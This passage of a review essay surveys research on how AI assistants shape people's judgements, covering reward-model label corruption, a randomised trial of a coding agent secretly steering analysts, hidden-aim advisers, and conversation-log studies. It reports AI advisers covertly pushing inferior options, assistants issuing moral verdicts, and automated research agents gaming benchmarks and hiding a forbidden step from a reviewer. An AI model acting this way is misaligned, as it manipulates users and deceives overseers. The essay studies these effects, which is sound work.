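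A false record can also change what people want. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes studies in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, and Wu cites experiments in which swapped choices affected later preferences and even voting intentions. An assistant that slightly misstates users' preferences when reminding them could therefore shift those preferences toward its misstatement.

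### How much label damage a reward model can hide

Wu also tested how false preferences in training data affect reward models. Using a public set of 160,800 comparisons, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of them and trained reward models of two sizes. For the smaller model, swapping about 16% of the labels halved the preferred response's average lead in score. For the larger model, it took about 33%. The share of test pairs ranked correctly, which developers usually check, hardly changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

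The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this. Suppose people choose response 1 over response 2 90% of the time. The two scores must then differ by

ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2

If one label in six is wrong, response 1 wins only about 77% of the recorded comparisons (0.9 × 5/6 + 0.1 × 1/6 ≈ 0.77), and the difference in scores falls by almost half, to about 1.2. Response 1 still ranks first, so a test that counts correct rankings shows no change.

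Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses and checked the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels are no better than coin flips. But the models trained on wrong labels gave their picks higher scores as the number of responses grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

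Swapping the labels of the closest 30% of pairs did far more harm than swapping those of the clearest 30%. This is worrying because people's preferences are probably least stable when the responses are close. But Wu reversed every label in the closest group, while a rater with no real preference would reverse only about half. None of these experiments shows what share of real labels is unstable.

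### Asking only for the facts

A developer might try to avoid unstable preferences by asking people or an AI only for facts, then applying a rule that people have already agreed on. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with made-up rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments. Each rule banned anything with at least one of three features, such as a short skirt in the clothing rule.

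One group of participants saw the rule and said whether each item broke it. Another group never saw the rule and only said which features were present, and the experimenters then applied the rule to their answers. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group judged each item. The two methods should logically agree, but the second yielded more violations under all four rules, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and comments.

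The rule was the same for both groups, so the difference came from how people judged the features. For 11 of the 12 features, people judging a violation were less likely to say the feature was present. Small differences in these judgments can add up under a rule like this. If each of three independent features appears to be present in 10% of items, 27% of items break the rule, and at 15%, 39% do.

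Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt when they knew they were judging a violation because a wrong verdict could harm somebody, while a wrong description would only be inaccurate. Telling the factual group what the judgement was about, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. It also did not matter whether people in the other group gave their verdict before or after listing the features.

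This makes it harder to build value judgements out of factual subtasks. When people decide how short a skirt must be to count as "short", they are partly deciding what to tolerate, and they seem to decide differently when they know what depends on the answer. The same could happen with a rubric that asks whether a novel's plot is "coherent" and fails the book if it is not. A grader who answers that question in isolation may set a stricter standard than a reader who is deciding whether to reject the book. In recursive reward modelling, the user still gives the final verdict and could be lenient, but only if the report shows that the plot was borderline. If a program combines the rubric scores instead, the user has no such opportunity.

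The direct verdicts are not necessarily better, since a school might want the stricter, more literal result. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct verdicts as the target because automated judges are usually meant to reproduce human judgement. By that standard, training on the factual labels reduced accuracy as much as adding 20% to 40% random errors to the labels.

### Two readings of the evidence

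On one reading of these studies, people form many of their preferences by judging, so delegation removes the activity that produces the preferences they were supposed to communicate. On another, people's unaided preferences are too unstable to be the standard for judging assistance, and a verdict that changes with assistance has not necessarily got worse. The two could both be true, since a preference formed while judging might not last a week. But the first favours having people keep judging raw outputs themselves, even when an assistant could do it, while the second favours better ways of finding out what people want, perhaps because informed preferences are better ones.

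Participants who showed criteria drift may have been learning what they wanted, or adjusting to whatever they saw. Choice blindness fits both readings, and also a simpler explanation, that people remember unfamiliar text poorly. The label-corruption results do not favour either reading, because they concern the effects of wrong labels and not where the labels come from. They do suggest that a developer could have a serious problem of either kind without noticing.

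The comparison of facts and norms counts against an extreme version of the second reading, in which unaided verdicts are mostly noise. If they were, they would not have been more lenient than the results of the factual method under all four rules. However, people may already have been inclined to leniency, so the result does not show that they formed a preference while judging.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, come closest to distinguishing between the interpretations. They asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in their own fields in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared in both rounds, and the researchers' two ratings of it agreed only moderately (reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the weights they gave to eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, did not change significantly.

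If people's scores are noisy, a single rating is a poor standard. But if their weights are stable, the result supports the proposal, because they could supply the weights and let an assistant do the scoring. It also counts against the idea that judging constantly remakes people's preferences. However, the researchers doing the rating had to use the eight qualities they were given, so they could not discover a ninth, and stable averages can hide individuals who changed in opposite directions. They were also experts with years of practice, like the dietitians who knew their sugar limits in advance. Their weights may well have come from judging ideas earlier in their careers, which leaves open how someone who had always delegated would acquire weights.

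Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and let it choose ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher out of 10, but the idea repeated unchanged from the first round rose by 0.44. The researchers conclude that the improvement disappears once they account for drift in the ratings. But the repeated idea's rise could be due to chance, so the tuning may have helped a little or not at all.

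AI judges can also be unstable, so the second reading is not a clear reason to replace people with them. Wu asked language models to compare responses and then told them, without giving any reason, that the response they had not chosen was much better. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching to that response was 91%.

A direct test would randomly assign people with no settled view either to grade raw outputs or to read an assistant's assessments. Weeks later, both groups would judge new cases unaided. Experimenters could look for the signs of a genuine preference that Ghafouri and colleagues list, including answers that stay the same over time, survive rewording and predict what people actually choose. If the first group showed these signs more strongly, judging would have helped them form preferences that delegation kept the others from forming. If both groups showed them equally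 weakly, delegation would have made little difference. None of the studies here made this comparison. Researchers can still measure an assistant's lean effect without settling the matter, because they don't need an unaided verdict as a standard.

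## Experiments on whether the assistant's view becomes the person's verdict

When a question has several defensible answers, experimenters can't count accepting the assistant's answer as a mistake. They can still measure how much the assistant's view affects people's verdicts by choosing at random which answer it favours. The random choice is unrelated to the problem or the person, so if verdicts vary with it, the assistant's view must be the cause.

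*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), starts from the usual assumption that when experts work with AI agents, the agent writes the code and does the calculations, while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. The proposal to let AI do the checking divides the work in much the same way.

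### Four choices and a recommendation

Fifty analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All of them practise causal inference, which uses data to estimate the effects of a programme or treatment. A Chinese news account, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), describes the task. A fictional farming cooperative offers its members an advisory service, and about 40% of them have signed up. The board will expand the service if it raises productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, and otherwise end it. The board has not defined "productivity".

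To produce an estimate, each analyst had to make four choices, and a competent person could defend either option in each:

| Choice | Options | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | All farms equal, or larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustment | 82% |
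| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% |

Some of these matters are not technical. If every farm has equal weight, a gain on a smallholding counts as much as a gain on a large estate. Whether that is right depends on the cooperative's purpose, and the board had left that judgment to the analyst.

For each choice and for the final recommendation, a hidden instruction told the agent to favour one option, chosen by coin flip. The agent had to raise the matter when the analysis reached it and make the best honest case for that option. It could not lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the instruction, and none guessed, according to a German report on the trial, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

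### From 86% agreement to a lean effect of 72 points

Across the four choices, analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time. Analysts who ignored the agent completely would still have agreed with it about half the time, so the 86% includes some agreement that the agent did not cause. The lean effect removes it. Let *a* be the share of analysts who choose option A when the agent favours A, and *b* the share who choose A when the agent favours B. Then

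lean effect = a − b

If the coin gives half the agents each lean, the overall rate of agreement is

agreement = ½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b)

The lean effect is therefore twice the agreement rate minus one, or 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72. In the simplest case, 86% of analysts choose A when the agent favours A and 14% choose A when the agent favours B, a difference of 72 points. The formula also works if analysts prefer one option to begin with. For example, if the rates of choosing A are 96% and 24%, the agreement rate and lean effect are the same.

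If nobody picks an option just to defy the agent, a lean effect of 72 points means 72% of the choices would have changed if the coin had landed the other way. The other 28% would have stayed the same, and half of those matched the agent by chance, so 86% matched the agent in total. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60 to 83 points, so most choices depended on the coin even at the low end. By the same formula, the effect was roughly 84 points for the measure of productivity and 62 for the farms covered.

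Many analysts probably had no view for the agent to change. KIberblick reports that on 77% of decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a side, and that on 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. This fits evidence that people often lack a settled preference until someone asks for one.

But the agent also changed views that analysts already held. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. When the agent then argued for the other option, 60% switched, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Herdağdelen and colleagues report a difference of 53 points (the percentages are rounded), with a p-value below .001. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent argued against the plan on two of the four choices, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

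### A weaker effect on the final recommendation

The agent's lean had less effect on the recommendation itself. When the agent favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points (p = 0.069, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance). With about 25 analysts on each side, the trial was too small to distinguish a moderate effect from none. The lean also made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this too could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

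Once analysts had an estimate, they had little left to decide, so looking only at this final step could overstate their control of the verdict. The board had fixed the threshold at 3% to 4%, and each of the four earlier choices could move the estimate by several percentage points. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the four earlier coin flips to predict whether an analyst would recommend expanding or ending the service. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

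Recursive reward modelling also bases a final verdict on subtask judgements. In the trial, the coin flips behind the subtasks largely determined the verdict, even though the agent had little clear influence on the last step. An experiment that randomised only the assistant's overall recommendation would have missed most of this effect. The 82% figure comes from a small sample and an analysis that was not in the registered plan. A task with a softer threshold might also leave the person more discretion over the final verdict.

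### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts answered a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. In their answers, 77% repeated arguments that the agent had made, some of them almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Most analysts remembered their decisions accurately, so this was not choice blindness.

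These figures are weaker evidence of unawareness than they may seem. Someone asked why they gave every farm equal weight will normally give a reason rather than name whoever suggested it. People also repeat arguments that have convinced them. The ownership ratings are stronger evidence, because that question asked analysts to compare their own contribution with the agent's. Even so, an analyst could reasonably feel that a recommendation was theirs because they had accepted the reasons for it and would put their name to it.

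The analysts' confidence did not reveal the agent's influence either. Analysts who followed the agent on all four choices averaged 71 on a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (would stake their professional reputation), and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how far they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence on them.

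People were poor at reporting this kind of influence before AI was involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listed prices of houses. The listed price influenced the valuations of estate agents, who had an average of seven to nine years' experience, as much as those of undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and attributed their valuations to the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

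### How far the trial generalises

The trial had one task, synthetic data and 50 participants who knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. But a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate difference between, say, junior and senior analysts.

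Expertise helped more in a study where solutions could be invalid. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some completeness to break the task down and scrutinise the agent's output. This may be consistent with the farming trial, because scrutiny can expose an invalid solution, but an analyst who scrutinises the case for equal weights will find nothing wrong with a perfectly good option.

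Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration gives researchers some room to choose an analysis that suits the results. This matters for borderline findings, such as the one on the recommendation, but hardly affects the main result, because the choice of analysis is very unlikely to create a 72-point difference between randomly assigned groups.

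The instruction to argue for one side is a bigger limitation. An ordinary agent might present both options or mention a choice only in passing, and the trial does not show how much influence it would have then. The trial may therefore overstate how hard a typical agent pushes. But ordinary agents also favor particular options. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it sides, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. An ordinary agent would therefore push nearly everyone the same way, whereas the trial's coin flips spread the influence evenly between the options.

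### Fewer serious flaws with the agent

The trial also produced evidence in favour of using the agent. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. Reviewers who did not know which analyses had involved AI found serious methodological or coding errors in 6 of the 11 analyses done without it, compared with 3 of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

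A gap of 55% against 6% is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. But 新智元 reports that the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how up to date their programming skills were. The comparison therefore can't establish how much of the gap the agent caused, though a capable coding agent very likely prevented some coding errors.

The flaws and the four choices are different kinds of problem. A coding error is wrong whatever the analyst wants, so an agent that prevents it helps them get what they want. The choice between equal and unequal weights depends on what somebody wants, and here the agent mostly supplied the answer. An assistant can prevent errors and supply preferences in the same hour. A company that measured only flaws and speed would correctly conclude that its analysts' work had improved, but it wouldn't find out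 who had decided which farms mattered.

### Suggested labels for what people meant

An assistant can change people's verdicts without arguing. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied a task in which people reviewed an assistant's suggestions. Online workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and decided which of 20 labels applied to each, such as whether a speaker expressed mistrust or described relying on data. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Schroeder and colleagues confirmed beforehand that even careful people disagree on this task.

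Some workers labelled the excerpts without help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. Among workers without help, 40% of GPT-4's labels had majority support. Among those who saw the suggestions, between 81% and 87% did, whether the suggestions appeared as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as highlighted options. Highlighting did affect unanimity, with all five workers agreeing on 38% of GPT-4's labels when the interface highlighted them, compared with 8% without suggestions.

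The suggestions also changed what the labels showed about the community. Without help, workers found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making data the rarest personal motivation. With text suggestions, they found 19, and data tied for second most common. This difference could reasonably have changed a health campaign planned from the labels.

The first figure is not necessarily the true one, because checking an excerpt against 20 labels is tedious and the suggestions may have reminded people of labels they would have accepted anyway. Schroeder and colleagues suggest another explanation, that GPT-4 interpreted some labels differently from the workers, who then adopted its interpretation. Both could have happened. With help, the workers spent no less time per excerpt and failed simple comprehension checks about as often, so they had not stopped paying attention.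 They also felt more confident and thought they understood the community better.

The results are most worrying for developers who test an AI grader against human labels. Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with people's using the F1 score, a measure of overlap on which 1 means a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both tests. The score for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen Llama's suggestions. A developer who lets people review a grader's ratings and then checks the grader against the reviewed ratings will therefore find good agreement with human judgement, partly because the grader's ratings influenced that judgement.

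Agreement between raters, another common sign of quality, rises for the same reason when they all see the same suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues caution that online workers may be especially easy to influence, and that people with expertise or ties to the community might resist more.

### Opinionated writing assistants and advisers with a hidden aim

A person's label can change without their opinion changing, so experimenters have to measure the opinion separately from the work that the AI helped with. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) did this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, with 1,506 people who wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant configured to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers then completed a survey of their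 own attitudes.

The assistant influenced both the posts and the survey answers. People could have accepted its suggested sentences in the posts just to save typing. That would not explain the survey answers, so they are better evidence that people's opinions changed. But people took the survey after writing, in the same sitting, so the change might not last. They may also have persuaded themselves by writing the post, which they would not do if an assistant only reported on a novel.

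A more recent experiment, published by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in September 2026, measured people's preferences before and after they took advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the experiment. The 233 participants rated four options for a financial or emotional decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. They then talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated the options again. One of the three advisers was neutral. The other two had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and one of those also had a set of established persuasion tactics.

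The advisers with a hidden aim raised the odds that people preferred an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. The largest shift was 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Adding persuasion tactics did not reliably increase the effect. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants still called the two advisers with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

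These advisers worked against the user, and the experimenters had designed one option to be the best, so people who followed the advice made a worse choice. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to the effects of honest assistants. It does suggest that giving an adviser an aim that conflicts with the user's interests can be enough to sway people, without special tricks. However, the decisions were hypothetical, and the advisers knew the participants' personality profiles, which most assistants judging a novel would not.

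### Whether honest persuasion is a loss of control

In the farming trial, the agent told the truth and argued well for a reasonable option. If a colleague had done the same, few people would say that the analyst had lost control of the analysis, because people are supposed to change their minds when they hear good reasons. Both options were also defensible, so nobody made a choice that a competent person would reject.

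The analysts' own views would not have been neutral either if they had worked alone. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) discusses a project in which many teams of researchers used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A reanalysis found that researchers' prior beliefs were a major source of the differences between the teams' results, because they influenced choices of method much like the four in the farming trial. When the experimenters gave two AI coding agents an anti-immigration view, the agents' average estimates barely changed. On a factual question, it may be better for an agent's habits to shape the analysis than a researcher's politics.

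The analysts were responding to reasons, but the agent had equally honest arguments for the other side that they had not heard. An analyst persuaded to weight farms equally would probably have been persuaded to favour large producers if the coin had landed the other way. Each analyst could give reasons for the result, but across the group, choices correlated much more strongly with the coin flip than with anything about the analysts. According to KIberblick, the agent influenced people by making the case for only one option and rarely explained why a competent expert might prefer the other.

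For one analyst with no view, this may be no great loss. If they would have been indifferent after hearing both cases, something had to settle the matter, and a good argument for either side will do. It matters more when a developer collects many such verdicts and treats them as evidence of what people want. Suppose 60% of raters would choose A over B after hearing both cases. Suppose also that an assistant has a lean effect of 72 points, and that the 28% who are unaffected by it divide 60 to 40 like everyone else. If the assistant favours A, 89% of the recorded verdicts will be for A, and if it favours B, only 17% will. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these shares into a difference in score between A and B:

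| Source of the verdicts | Share choosing A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who have heard both cases | 60% | 0.4 |
| Assistant favours A | 89% | 2.1 |
| Assistant favours B | 17% | −1.6 |

The raters have a mild preference for A. The reward model learns a strong preference for whichever option the assistant favoured, and collecting more verdicts with the same assistant makes that result more certain. IT之家 reports a similar warning from Herdağdelen and colleagues that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus. So even when persuasion is honest and each person keeps reasonable control of their own decision, people as a group can lose control of what the system learns.

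This conclusion depends on the assistant's arguments being one-sided. If people had heard the best case for both options and still chose A, it would be odd to discount their verdict just because an AI had explained the options.

### Separating persuasion from going along

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". Someone who goes along accepts the agent's option because it is easy, or because the agent seems competent, without weighing the argument. The analyst who wrote "let use you recomendation" may have done this, or may have thought the recommendation over and found it better, but the lean effect is the same either way.

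One way to distinguish deferring to the agent from weighing its reasons is to vary the reasons it gives as well as the option it favors. Some analysts would see only the agent's preference, others would also see its best argument, and others would instead see an irrelevant argument of the same length. If all three moved people equally, the analysts would mostly be deferring. If only the good argument had a large effect, they would mostly be weighing reasons. The irrelevant argument is necessary because people may defer to anything that looks like support. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, over-reliance was clearest when a wrong verdict came with apparent support.

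A second test could follow a few weeks later, with a new problem and no agent. The agent's original argument should not apply to the new problem, because if it did, an analyst might repeat the earlier choice out of either persuasion or habit. Suppose the agent had argued for equal weights because every farm has one vote in the cooperative. The new problem could involve a fishing cooperative where votes depend on the size of the catch. An analyst who had accepted the argument should now be less inclined to weight everyone equally, while one who had only picked up the practice would have no reason to change it.

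Judging by the confidence interval in the October trial, either test could detect a difference of about 23 points between two groups' lean effects with 80% probability if each group had 50 analysts. That would easily show whether a bare preference had half the effect of a good argument, but detecting a difference of ten points would take more than 250 analysts in each group.

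## Records of delegated judgement in use, and of skill over time

In ordinary use, people decide for themselves what to hand over to an AI assistant, whereas in an experiment the researchers choose the task and what the assistant will argue. Records of ordinary use can show how often people ask AI for a verdict, but rarely what they would have decided without it.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish asking a model for background information from delegation, in which someone adopts its recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. Chat logs also tend to stop too early to show delegation, because they usually capture the request and the answer, but the decision happens elsewhere.

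### Moral verdicts in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models did the reading. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks:

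| Risk | Meaning | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant could lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | The user delegates moral judgements to the assistant | "I only trust your ethical guidance" |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values | The user outsources decisions in many areas of life |

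These are ratings of *potential*. Sharma and colleagues compare the situation to a patient who relies on a doctor for both treatment and information. The doctor could override the patient's wishes, but whether that happens depends on the doctor.

Severe cases were rare. The most common was severe reality distortion, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two risks were severe less often, but still in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated at least moderate on one of the three risks, compared with about 5% for healthcare and under 1% for software development.

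In conversations with a moderate or severe risk to value judgements, users typically asked questions such as "am I wrong?", and the assistant gave a verdict on them or someone they knew. It called partners toxic or narcissistic and told users to leave them. Nearly all these users had asked for the verdict, and few argued with it. The assistant was giving the final verdict on the kind of question that the proposal reserves for people.

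Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgements in none. Some users had sent a message that the assistant wrote, regretted it at once, and came back to say "it wasn't me".

That zero is almost uninformative, as Sharma and colleagues largely acknowledge. A user counted only if they realised that a judgement was not really theirs and said so in the same conversation. The reader of the slanted report, who comes away sincerely wanting a short, quick novel, would never do this. The method can detect a message that didn't fit someone's values, but it would nearly always miss a change in those values.

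Sharma and colleagues ask whether a judgement is authentic to the person's values, meaning lasting principles rather than passing preferences. This definition can be hard to apply when someone first forms a view about what they will tolerate in a partner while talking to the assistant, because there may be no earlier view to compare it with.

The exact rates also deserve some caution. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a "mild" case rated "moderate" would count as a match, and the 8% figure depends on the boundary between those two levels. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The study covers only one company's users, and because it looks at each conversation separately, it cannot show what anyone did next.

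### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations rated moderate or severe on any of the three risks received an above-average share of thumbs up, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. The share was well below average only where there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, and those signs often included regret.

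Users therefore seem to mark an assistant down when they notice a problem, so the ratings are little help with problems they don't notice. But the ratings do not show that users prefer being misled. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Someone in the middle of a painful breakup may have appreciated the sympathy. Sharma and colleagues also allow that people may have a robust desire to defer, in which case the ratings would accurately reflect what they want.

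Training on this kind of approval could make the problem worse. To test one step of that process, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement. They sampled up to 32 replies to each and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. The behaviour was about as common in these replies as in replies chosen without the reward model. The reward model therefore did not correct the behaviour, but it also did not amplify it, as raw user ratings might have done. Because the prompts were artificial, the results are weak evidence of how often the behaviour would occur in normal use.

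The share of risky conversations in the feedback data rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain the whole increase. Sharma and colleagues don't know what caused it. One possible explanation is that people with ordinary complaints may stop leaving feedback as models make fewer basic mistakes, so emotional conversations would make up more of the feedback that remains.

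### Who makes the planning decisions

Programmers' use of AI agents looks much more like the proposed division of labour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

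Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. This describes the averages fairly, but a planning decision is weak evidence that the person set the preference behind it. Suppose someone asks for a program to rank grant applications, Claude suggests ranking them by cost per person helped, and the user replies "yes, do that". A log could reasonably record the decision as the user's, though the standard came from Claude. A classifier that must assign the decision to either the user or Claude has no good way to record this. The analysts in the October 2026 randomised trial also approved every choice that the agent had argued them into.

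Execution decisions can also contain preferences. If some applications have no budget, the program has to drop them or estimate the missing figures. This coding choice determines who is considered for a grant, but a count of decisions gives it the same weight as naming a file.

The data on expertise are more encouraging for delegation. The classifier rated users' expertise at the task by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and who tended to correct whom. Claude took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. Sessions ended in verified success, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time for novices and 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce, and catches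 the unusual case that the script gets wrong. The accountant has delegated all of the programming but still understands and corrects the result, so handing over more work does not have to mean having less control.

The link between expertise and success is partly circular, though. A model judged both from the same transcript, and a session in which the user corrects Claude well will tend to score highly on both. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind and value of work, which addresses some other explanations but not this one. The study also defined success as achieving what the user set out to do, but a user who had adopted Claude's aim along the way might look just as successful. It left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity, so the 70% figure covers only sessions in which Claude could consult a person.

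### When the goal is a set of benchmarks

People can hand over much more of the work if they can measure what they want. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on AI safety research. They had teams of AI agents try to reduce ten common faults, including deception, flattery and invented facts, one at a time in a small open model. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes and received a score on three to five public benchmarks. They repeated this for up to 48 hours.

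The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on larger models. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and spent up to eight hours on each idea. After 6.4 hours on average, the agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven faults.

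Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest between people and agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each of the agents' best methods was selected from roughly 150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them, a result that is more informative about how to divide the work. They conclude that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for methods, and people should refine what the agents find.

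So people would set the goal by choosing the tests. This is a real form of control, and easier to inspect than a thumbs up, but someone has to know the subject well enough to choose the tests. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. One test for flattery evidently did not capture what people mean by flattery, but several tests from different sources came closer.

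The agents also sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of their attempts and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected it. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. People had foreseen these tactics and written rules against them, but such rules are much harder to write for work whose quality nobody can measure.

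### Choosing between research proposals

Safety research begins with deciding what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make that decision. Models were shown 92 pairs of research proposals and had to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced safety researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

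With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the models are hard to rank and a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored close to chance on this one, so being good at practical tasks does not seem to make a model good at judging proposals.

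The human figure of 77% agreement comes after discussion and filtering. Researchers at first agreed with each other only 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores, then kept only the judgements that people felt strongly about, which raised agreement to 68%. Agreement reached 77% in the final set, which included only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores and limited how often any proposal appeared. The test therefore covers the minority of choices on which experts more or less agree. On most other choices, there may be no expert view for a model to match.

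Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers who had talked to different partners, so it did not rise simply because partners talked each other into the same answer. Some of the original disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which a conversation can fix. This fits the hopeful idea that people's verdicts converge when they are better informed. But part of the rise came from selecting the confident judgements, and discussion also exposed real disagreements about which techniques would work.

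A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. The commenter may be right, and both groups might do better with more time.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals written by AI agents with the papers that human researchers in four fields later wrote. The agents were better at finding the directions a field was working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches it pursued. This fits poorly with the idea that people decide what to do and AI decides how, because the agents were weaker at the "how". Matching human researchers is a questionable standard, since an original proposal would also fail to match. However, experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to the AI ideas that no human paper shared, so most of these were probably not overlooked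 opportunities.

### An override rate of 0.58%

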